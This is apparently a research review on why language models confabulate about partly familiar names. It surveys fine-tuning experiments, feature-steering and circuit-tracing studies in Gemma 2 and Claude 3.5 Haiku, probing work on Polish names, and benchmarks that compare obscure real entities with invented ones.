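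Attention to the name can't be the whole explanation, though. With the penalty in place, the model did better on the questions about real entities even though its attention to their names fell further. The baseline also exaggerates the decline, because fine-tuning on known people raises attention to names. Blocking that rise left the baseline model with 9.2% less attention to names and 3.7% lower accuracy, so some of the reported drop may only reflect the absence of this gain.

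By contrast, when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its earlier knowledge within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They traced the damage to the layers that store facts and reproduced it in a toy network without attention. The two results may be compatible. Zucchet and colleagues trained their model only on biographies, both before and during fine-tuning, whereas Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a general model to answer questions, a task in which attention could change more.

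If new facts do weaken attention to names, a model would rely more on the rest of the question and name a plausible university for anyone. It would then confabulate about unseen names as readily as about partly familiar ones, contrary to what the familiarity explanation predicts. Dang and colleagues' tests of wording fit this greater reliance on the rest of the question. After they trained a model on unknown people in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

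### Changing names without changing facts

In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places lie in real countries, varying only the form of the places' names. One set had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and the other had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets perfectly. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with the name-like set and by at most 4 with the identifiers.

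The damage was greater when the new facts were about more name-like strings. With 10,000 new facts, it was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two intermediate mixtures, and 10.3 points for the most name-like set. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to overlap in how the model represents names internally. If "Bergadena" is represented similarly to "Milan", teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to say that Milan is in Greece.

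The same overlap could plausibly have the reverse effect, with the model answering questions about an unseen name using what it learned about similar names. This would fit the overconfidence of Zucchet and colleagues' model about people absent from its training, whose names shared all their parts with those of people it was trained on. If so, an invented name in a test may be more familiar to the model than the test's designer intended. But Kaplan and colleagues varied what the names looked like rather than how often they appeared in training, and they measured errors about other places.

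Training can also make a model more likely to treat a name it has never seen as real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that treated one false claim as true. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including 24 invented things that the documents did not mention, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The average probability of "real" for these invented things rose from 0.8% to 34%. For famous fictional names such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.2% to 6%, and for real names it stayed at about 95%.

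So the models became more likely to treat things they had never read about as real, though their existing knowledge of Hogwarts largely protected them from the same mistake there. This is a general change in how readily the models accept that a name refers to something real, and it doesn't show what repeated mentions of "orrenite" would do. The models also weren't asked for facts about the mineral, so it is unclear whether a model that calls orrenite real would also invent its chemical formula.

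None of these experiments varied how often a name appeared in training while holding fixed how often the facts about that person appeared, and nobody appears to have published one that does. In the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used, every sentence that mentions a person also states a fact about them, so familiarity and knowledge increase together. Dang and colleagues' rewordings have the same limitation.

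The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could invent a group of people and train a model on text that mentions some of them fifty times, some five times and some never, in sentences that reveal nothing about them, such as "Darreus Hsiao was also there". They would also thoroughly teach the model about a second group and train it to say "I don't know" about a third. Then they would ask it where the people in the first group were born. If familiarity with a name makes the model less likely to abstain, it should give more confident wrong answers about the people mentioned more often. If abstention depends on whether the model has learned the fact itself, the number of mentions should make no difference.

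### From small models to chatbots

Some of these results have held up in other models. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in models of up to 400 million parameters and in one with a different architecture. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap between judging and producing facts in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could do neither for little-documented events, could judge an answer but not give it for better-documented ones, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

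The plateau may be much less visible in ordinary pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues found that it shortened when some people appeared far more often than others, as they do on the web. This is consistent with OLMo recalling common facts early. The number of biographies needed to learn a fact is even less likely to apply to ordinary pretraining, because it varied with the order of training in one small model.

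Invented biographies also leave out most of what makes a real name partly familiar. Every invented person has the same few kinds of facts, each stated about equally often. A real researcher may appear in hundreds of reference lists that contain clues to their field but don't give their birthplace. Random biographies contain no such clues, so a model trained on them can't make an error like the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation.

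The models of Zucchet and of Dang had also never learned to abstain. Zucchet's could only continue a biography, and Dang's learned from examples that always gave an answer. Their errors show how a model fails to learn a fact or loses it, but not whether familiarity with a name makes a model less likely to abstain. To test this, researchers need a model that declines to answer questions about some names, and a way to change how strongly it recognises a name.

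## Circuit experiments on how a recognised name switches off abstention

Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both decline some questions about unfamiliar names, and researchers have found features in each model that track whether it recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues found them in Gemma 2 in November 2024 and presented the work at ICLR in 2025. Anthropic's researchers found similar features in Claude in March 2025. Strengthening or suppressing these features changed whether the model answered, but both teams had to make large adjustments. A later study found that the Gemma features have little effect at the strengths they normally reach.

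### Finding the features in Gemma 2

An internal state combines many pieces of information, so Ferrando and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to take it apart. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the state, x, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a measures how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so only a few are active in any state. Many of the directions respond to a single recognisable concept and can serve as features.

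The team took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had the base version of Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and recorded which features were active at the last word-piece of the name. The model has not yet read "was directed by" at that point, so the features active there can depend on the name but not on which fact the sentence needs.

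To find features that respond to known names, the team gave each feature a separation score:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f(known) is the share of known names for which the feature is active, and f(unknown) is the share of unknown names. A feature active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that respond to unknown names. The team scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and picked the one whose lowest score was highest, which favours features that work for all four kinds of name. The best features were in the middle layers of the model.

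In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two Gemma models in the study, the known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The team also tried 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have seen. The known-entity feature was active for 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity feature for 53%, so neither was active for many of them. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested both features on 800 names from Ferrando and colleagues' test set and found an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature.

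Unfamiliar names often contain unlikely sequences of word-pieces, so the features might only be measuring how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found that, in both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability the model had given to the word-piece was never above 0.07.

The team's labelling of names matters more for the familiarity explanation. The team counted a name as known if the model gave at least two right answers about it and unknown if it gave none, and discarded every name with exactly one. That removed many of the clearest cases of names the model recognises but knows little about. Other partly familiar names probably remained in both groups, since a film could count as known if the model got only two of its six facts right. The features therefore separate the two extremes well, but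 the scores don't show how active the features are for partly familiar names.

### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma 2, then used them to steer the chat version, which has learned to abstain. The steering worked, which they take as evidence that assistant training reuses a mechanism for recognising names that the model had acquired in pretraining.

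Researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. As the model processed each question, they added a feature's direction to its internal state at the end of the name and at the few tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as large as the internal state. When they added the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly every question. When they added the known-entity feature, it declined only slightly fewer questions than the unmodified model. It declined far fewer when they instead edited its weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-entity direction.

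The known-entity result is the most direct test of the familiarity explanation, and it is the weakest of the three results. If recognising a name switches off abstention, making an unknown name look recognised should greatly reduce abstention. Adding the unknown-entity feature also made Llama 3.1 8B abstain more, but adding the known-entity feature did not make it abstain less. The effects in Gemma 2 9B were similar to those in the 2B model but smaller.

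The weight-editing result supports the explanation better. The edited model could no longer use the unknown-entity direction, and it answered more often. A partly familiar name could have the same effect if it did not activate the unknown-entity feature.

Steering this strong can also have erratic effects. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, it answered Berlin. When they added the unknown-entity feature at strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it started to describe a "professional soccer player", and at 600 it declined again. At higher strengths, most of its replies began with stray characters.

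Gemma 2 2B also answers many questions about unknown names without steering. Che and Li asked it 400 such questions and it abstained on only 33%, so much of this model's guessing must have some cause other than a recognised name.

### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features affect the retrieval of facts. Attention heads are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. In Gemma 2, heads in the early layers gather the parts of a name at its last word-piece, and heads in later layers copy facts linked to the name to the position where the answer begins. One later head promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic".

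These later heads attended more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the known-entity feature increased their attention to an unknown one. The team compared these changes with the effects of ten randomly chosen features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B.

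Recognising a name might therefore make the model less likely to abstain and also make it retrieve more of what it has linked to the name, which for a partly familiar name might be a nationality or a field of research. The resulting answer would be false but plausible for that person, like the machine-learning titles that chatbots invented for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this, because they measured attention rather than the content of wrong answers.

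Che and Li found that the known-entity feature does not control retrieval by itself. They asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 entities, using both a common name and a rare one for each, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Accuracy with the rare name rose by 10.6 points when they copied in the whole internal state from the common name at a single position in one layer. It did not improve (−0.2 points) when they copied only the activity of the known-entity feature.

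### Four names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers worked in the other direction, tracing individual answers back to the features that produced them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method. Researchers train a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate part of the model, then replace that part with it. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt.

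The first prompt was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sport made Claude more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and Claude declined. Features that respond to any message in the chat format fed into the "can't answer" features, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened them. A general feature for first names helped to activate the unfamiliar-name features, so those may also be active by default whenever a name appears.

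When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated known-entity and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, so Claude answered.

The team then asked Claude to name a paper by each of two AI researchers. Claude replied that it could not confidently name one by Josh Batson, who works at Anthropic. The known-answer features were inactive, and the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active, much as they had been for Batkin. Batson is a published researcher, so his name may well appear in the training text. If so, appearing there isn't enough for a name to activate the known-answer features.

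Claude wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with the paper "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. As the familiarity explanation predicts, Claude recognised the name, this recognition weakened abstention, and Claude made a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field.

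Activating the known-answer features made Claude invent a sport for Batkin and a paper for Batson, and stronger activation increased the effect for Batson. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". For Karpathy, suppressing the active features substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Claude decline.

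The Anthropic team presented these results as corroborating those from Gemma. The two studies agree that such features affect abstention, but they differ on which changes have a large effect:

| Change to the model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen unknown-name features | Declines nearly every question | Declines more often | Still answers about Jordan |
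| Suppress unknown-name features | Declines far less often | Declines less often | Invents a sport for Batkin |
| Strengthen known-entity or known-answer features | Declines slightly less often | Does not decline less often | Invents a sport for Batkin and a paper for Batson |

In Claude, strengthening name recognition was enough to make the model confabulate, as the familiarity explanation requires. In Gemma and Llama, it had little or no effect. One possible reason is that the Anthropic team activated a group of features together, whereas Ferrando and colleagues added one at a time. Gemma 2 2B also abstains much less by default, so a known-entity feature has less abstention to switch off.

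### How much the Karpathy error shows

Karpathy is the only one of the four names for which Claude gave a false answer without any intervention, so the account of how these errors arise naturally rests on a single case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit that can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because Claude evidently linked him to deep learning, and the research team attributes its wrong answer to that link. He has also written well-known papers, and Claude may have learned some of their titles without being able to produce them, just as GPT-4o could recognise who wrote an obscure paper when it could not name the author.

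The intervention on Karpathy is also hard to interpret. Suppressing known-answer features made Claude less certain about Jordan too, although it knew his sport. The experiment therefore shows that Claude needs these features to answer, whether or not it knows the fact, but not that their weak natural activity for Karpathy kept it from abstaining. A closer test would set the features to zero and no lower, since they are inactive for Batson. If Claude then declined to answer, the difference in recognition would explain why it treated the two researchers differently.

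The Anthropic team also reports that the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, and that strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that the features and connections they found capture only part of the mechanism.

Some of the missing part may be in attention. The attribution graphs show how information moves between features but not why the model attends to one word rather than another, and in Gemma the entity features changed where the model attends. Anthropic also notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a researcher needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. That much work makes it hard to check dozens of names like Karpathy's in the same way.

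### Other models and other features

Later studies have produced mixed results. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B with a familiarity direction derived from Polish names, and both raised and lowered its abstention rate. Che and Li cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model. In that replication, steering a single feature did not improve calibration, and removing several features increased hallucination.

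Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that Gemma 2 2B can represent a name as invented and still answer the question. They compared questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with matching questions about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. One feature from a sparse autoencoder was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. But amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not make the model abstain more often.

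They also calculated the difference between the model's average internal states for invented and real names. This difference separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with it made the model abstain less and fabricate more. Steering worked better with a direction that pointed towards words that tend to open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", and away from words that tend to open confident ones, such as "The". This reduced fabrication about invented names from about 70% to about 40%.

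Ferrando and colleagues produced near-total abstention in the same model using a feature in layer 15 of 26. Galeone and colleagues may have failed to do so because they amplified a feature in layer 22, by which point whether the model will answer may already be largely determined. A feature can therefore reliably detect unknown names without influencing abstention, so researchers have to test each feature's effect separately.

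Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction that detects invented names and one that promotes refusal words. The angle was about 83 degrees in Gemma 2 2B and similar in three other models. By itself, a nearly right angle is weak evidence that detection and abstention are separate, because the team found equally large angles for behaviours that are easy to steer. They warn against using the angle to predict whether steering will work.

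### The features at their natural strength

Strongly steering a feature may change a model's behaviour even if the model does not use that feature in ordinary operation, because a very large push could affect parts of the model that the feature does not normally influence. Che and Li therefore tested the two Gemma features at values that occur without intervention.

They first repeated the original steering with the unknown-entity feature on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had identified abstentions by searching for stock phrases, a method that would have put the rate for the same steered replies at 92%. Steering does increase abstention, but the scoring method accounts for part of the near-total abstention in the original study.

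The steering had pushed the feature to about 118, while on unedited questions its median was about 5 and its maximum about 32. On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the feature to about 15.5 at the end of the name only, which is higher than it naturally reaches for roughly 95% of names. Abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could easily be due to chance. Setting the feature to 118 at the same position raised abstention to 49%.

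Next they paired questions about known names with questions of the same type about unknown names and swapped feature values within each pair. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. If a feature accounted for this whole difference, giving a known name its unknown partner's value would raise abstention to the unknown name's level, and the reverse swap would lower it to the known name's level.

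Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the difference between the average internal states for known and unknown names, in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama abstained 45 points more often on unknown names. The table shows how much of the natural difference each swap reproduced or removed:

| What they swapped | Rise in abstention when a known name gets the unknown name's value | Fall in abstention when an unknown name gets the known name's value |
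|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broad direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, broad direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero. A general weakness of natural-strength edits is unlikely to explain this, because Che and Li raised refusals by 29 percentage points when they used the same kind of edit on a direction for refusing instructions.

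The last column shows the closest test of the familiarity explanation, which makes an unknown name look known and measures whether the model stops abstaining. In Gemma, the broad direction removed 61% of the difference, or about 17 percentage points of abstention. In Llama, it removed only about 3 points. So recognition seems to suppress abstention in Gemma, but the signal extends beyond the single feature that Ferrando and colleagues steered.

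The small effect in Llama doesn't rule out the same mechanism there. Che and Li changed the internal state at one word-piece in one layer. If Llama also encodes that a name is unknown at other word-pieces or in other layers, or if later layers compensate for the change, it could still abstain.

The Gemma result has a different limitation. Che and Li used the original study's labels, which count a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. The broad direction may therefore reflect how familiar the name is, how many facts the model has learned about it, or both. Copying the direction from a known name to an unknown one does not separate the two, so the fall in abstention could come from an internal signal that facts are available rather than from familiarity with the name.

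## Probing experiments on whether the internal signal tracks facts or only the name

Probing experiments try to separate familiarity with a name from access to facts about it, without changing the model. Researchers record a signal from the model's internal state before it starts to answer, then compare that signal with the answers. If the signal reflects only familiarity, it should distinguish famous names from invented ones even when the model answers questions about the famous ones incorrectly, but it should not separate right answers from wrong ones when the names are equally familiar.

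### Familiar names without reliable facts

In the first of the two Polish studies, Brzezinka asked the Bielik models who or what each name referred to, told them to answer in one sentence, and recorded their activity at the last token of the prompt. Alongside trained probes, the study used two measures that need no training. Both describe how a layer's activity is spread over its neurons:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

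IPR = p₁² + p₂² + …

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and pᵢ is its share of the total squared activity. IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.001 if a thousand neurons share it equally. S is the entropy, which increases as the activity spreads out. Brzezinka thought that recalling knowledge might concentrate activity in a few neurons, while making something up might spread it widely.

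The better of these two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every model size. Trained probes reached 0.99 to 1.00. Brzezinka graded answers only for the athletes, taking five from each model about each of the 42 famous ones:

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | All five answers right, strict grading | All five right, lenient grading | At least three right, lenient grading |
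|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The AUROC is about the same at every model size, while the number of athletes described correctly rises steeply. Famous and invented names are so easy to separate that the test can't show whether larger models become better at recognising names. The last column suggests that even the smallest model knew who many of the athletes were. When small models failed, they usually identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

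Although these are confabulations about partly familiar names, and the false title suits a footballer, suppressed abstention can't explain them because the models had almost no tendency to abstain. Only the largest model refused, once about an obscure athlete and once about an invented one. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B often declined when given the same prompts.

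The obscure athletes looked much more like the invented ones than like the famous ones. The better untrained measure separated famous from obscure athletes with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, but obscure from invented athletes with scores of only 0.70 to 0.82, and some of the separation between obscure and invented athletes may come from how the invented names are spelled. These models had therefore probably seen many of the obscure names rarely, if at all. The study's clearest examples of partly familiar names are famous ones whose details the smaller models got wrong.

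### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka also tested whether the signals could separate the famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Lenient grading at different thresholds gave eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group. The AUROC of the trained probes ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and in three of the eight comparisons it was lower than the AUROC a probe had reached on randomly shuffled labels. The highest value came from the 11B model, which described 33 athletes correctly and nine incorrectly. A sample of 42 names is too small to show that the internal state lacks information about correctness, but fame was clearly much easier to detect.

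The study reports better results for semantic entropy, which groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. With the 11B model, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.87. But that test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whereas the probes were tested only within the famous group.

Under strict grading, the 11B model was right about 19 famous athletes. If every obscure and invented athlete counts as wrong, the wrong group contains 84 unfamiliar names and 23 famous ones. A signal that perfectly separated famous names from the rest, but ranked the famous ones at random, would score (84 × 1 + 23 × 0.5) / 107, or about 0.89. Semantic entropy could therefore have reached 0.87 without any information about which famous athletes the model would get right. The same problem affects any test of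 error prediction that mixes famous and unfamiliar names.

### Familiarity and popularity

For the follow-up study, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish names, divided them into tenths by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over one year, and added 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, a probe was trained to separate the three most viewed tenths from the invented names, and its score was used to measure familiarity. The models included Bielik and PLLuM, two families adapted to Polish, and the multilingual families Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

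A pilot on the first study's real names had found an average rank correlation of 0.75 between familiarity and page views. Half of those names were famous and half obscure, though, and a measure that merely separated the two groups would also reach 0.75. Brzezinka reports that the relationship held within the famous group as well. With names from the whole range of popularity, the correlations were lower:

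| Family | Correlation between familiarity and page views | AUROC, real against invented names, largest model | Accuracy on the most viewed tenth, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 | 68% |
| PLLuM | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 25% of answers given |
| Qwen3 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.86 | 16% |

Training the probe on popular names makes its score correlate somewhat with popularity. But Brzezinka used the same procedure for every model family, so this can't explain why the correlation was nearly zero in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Those models' internal states differed between real and invented names, but hardly at all between famous names and ones that few people look up. The probes may have partly detected spelling, since a classifier given only short letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.79.

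Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% on the least viewed tenth to 68% on the most viewed tenth. More exposure to a name probably increases both familiarity and the number of facts learned, so the two could rise together even if the signal contained no information about facts. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict Bielik-11B's errors after accounting for page views and domain (p = 0.013). The signal may reflect available facts, or it may measure exposure better than page views do. Mozafari and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. They asked models to judge how popular entities were, and the judgements followed counts from the training text more closely than Wikipedia popularity, even for rare entities.

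The signal depended little on the language of the question. Brzezinka applied probes trained on Polish questions to English questions about the same names, and vice versa, and the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. On names that were new to the probes, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. Both studies essentially asked only who or what a name refers to, so they can't show whether the signal would differ between a footballer's club and the street where the footballer grew up, as a signal about a particular fact would have to.

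Both studies are preprints by a single author, and all the names are Polish. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. Brzezinka checked 615 of the lenient grades by hand and found two anomalies, and GPT-5.2 agreed with about 90% of 960 grades in the second study. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain Bielik-11B's rise from 6% to 68%, although each tenth's accuracy is based on only about 24 names.

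### When Gemma-4 declines

Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B habitually declined to answer, so it was the only one in which familiarity with a name could have suppressed that habit. In the first study, Brzezinka found that the model declined on all five attempts for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones.

The follow-up compared these refusals with one of the untrained measures. Among famous athletes, Brzezinka used it to separate the seven Gemma declined to describe from the others, with an AUROC of 0.96. Those seven were less familiar, as the familiarity explanation predicts, but they are a small sample. Among obscure and invented athletes, the measure hardly predicted refusals, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

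How often Gemma declined to answer also depended on what kind of thing the name referred to. In the larger sample of real names, it declined 52% to 64% of the time for athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of the time for cities. It may have learned to be cautious about biographies in particular. If so, it could decline far more often for a musician than for an equally familiar city.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

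An earlier study supports the contrary view that the internal state at a name shows how much the model knows about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They averaged the internal states from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model and trained a probe called KEEN to predict the share of questions about the name that the model would answer correctly.

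The data covered 3,472 names with about five questions each, and the team tested KEEN on names left out of its training data. Across six models, its predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The predictions of KEEN versions trained on generated biographies correlated at 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of statements that Wikipedia supported.

Page views did much worse, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32 on the questions. But the team used raw view counts, which a few very famous names dominate. With a thresholded logarithm of the counts, the correlation for one model's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN remained ahead in every setting, so the signal predicts accuracy better than page views, though the comparison with raw counts exaggerates its advantage.

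Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. KEEN's score for the subject rose by 0.18 on average, and accuracy rose by 0.16. The paragraphs presumably repeated the name as well as stating facts, so a signal that tracks only familiarity with the name could have risen in the same way.

Accuracy on other names fell during this training, but their scores hardly changed. The team picked out 85 names that showed this pattern. Their average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the team passed the internal states for these names directly to the end of the network, skipping the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still held the facts but had stopped producing them. In these cases the signal reflected more than the name, but a high score did not mean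 that the model would answer correctly.

KEEN's results are compatible with Brzezinka's. KEEN predicts a model's average accuracy on questions about each name, and the names range from thoroughly documented to obscure, whereas Brzezinka's hardest test compared famous athletes with one another. KEEN also gives each name a single score, whatever the question, so it can't identify the missing facts that matter for a partly familiar name. Gottesman and Geva point out that it could estimate a model to be 55% accurate about Napoleon without showing that the model can't correctly name the military academy he attended.

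KEEN may also work partly by detecting what kind of thing a name refers to. Gottesman and Geva translated the internal states into words and found that words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy. The models were more accurate than average about the politicians, sports teams and films associated with those words. A probe that detected only these categories could therefore predict accuracy to some extent, even if it could not tell a well-known film from an obscure one.

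Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that this problem is widespread. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors by detecting history questions. They estimate how much of a predictor's total score comes from such cues, subtract that amount, and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They find that existing methods rely heavily on the cues. A name's fame is probably a similar cue, because a famous name is likely to be familiar to most models.

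In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were about to answer correctly. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This suggests the probes weren't just relying on shortcuts specific to one dataset, but they could still have relied on a cue that carries over between datasets, such as how famous a name is.

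Tests that compare different facts about the same entities give stronger evidence that the signal tracks facts. Tamoyan and colleagues' probe for individual facts is closer to such a test than KEEN is, because the model could recall some facts but not others about many of their entities. A conclusive test would compare right and wrong answers within each entity, so that the familiarity of the name could not explain the probe's accuracy.

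Models that reason at length before answering may need different tests. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B used heavy reasoning, a linear probe on its internal state before the answer predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76.

### Feeling of knowing in people and models

Psychologists call the sense that an answer is in memory a "feeling of knowing", and they have separated it from knowledge of the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, repeatedly showed people two-digit arithmetic problems and gave them 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling an answer and calculating it. The choice depended more on how often people had seen parts of the problem than on whether they knew the answer. When a familiar multiplication reappeared as an addition with the same numbers, people were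 just as likely to think they knew the answer. They might have been recalling the answer to the original problem, so Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, showed some problems many times but usually cleared the screen before anyone could answer. Familiarity with the problem still determined the choice. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found a related error. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "annualized credit" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). That error depends on confidence in a subject rather than exposure to a name, so a language model with the same tendency would confabulate about unseen names in fields it knows well.

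Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the term without claiming that models have a human-like mechanism or any experience. They asked models whether they could answer a question and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then trained seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six of them J became worse at separating the questions a model could answer from those it could not. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, which is barely above chance. When the team trained the models to judge their knowledge instead, the AUROC rose in all seven.

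A model's judgement of whether it can answer therefore doesn't directly reflect the facts it has. Some models more often said they could not answer questions that they would have answered correctly, while the larger Qwen models more often said they could answer questions that they got wrong. The larger models' errors resemble confabulation about partly familiar names. But Fu and colleagues did not vary how familiar the names were, so their results don't show whether recognising a name makes a model more likely to say it can answer.

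## Direct comparisons of obscure real names with invented ones

If recognising a name makes a model less likely to abstain, questions about obscure real things should get more wrong answers than the same questions about invented things. Fan and colleagues tested this in February 2026, and the result matched the prediction. Other tests suggest the result depends heavily on what the invented names look like and on whether the model ever declines to answer.

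### Obscure and invented artworks and papers

Fan and colleagues' benchmark mainly tests long conversations, but they also ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. The 150 questions about geography, history and science mixed extremely obscure facts with invented ones, so they can't be used to compare the two. The other 200 can, because they were divided into four groups of 50: artworks by lesser-known artists that local galleries had exhibited, research papers with fewer than 50 citations, invented artworks, and invented papers.

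The real and invented items shared a set of question templates. Questions on a paper were about its authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a code that identifies a publication). Questions on an artwork were about who made it, when, in what medium, which museum department houses it, or which culture or period it comes from.

In both fields, the models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues describe the gap as pronounced.

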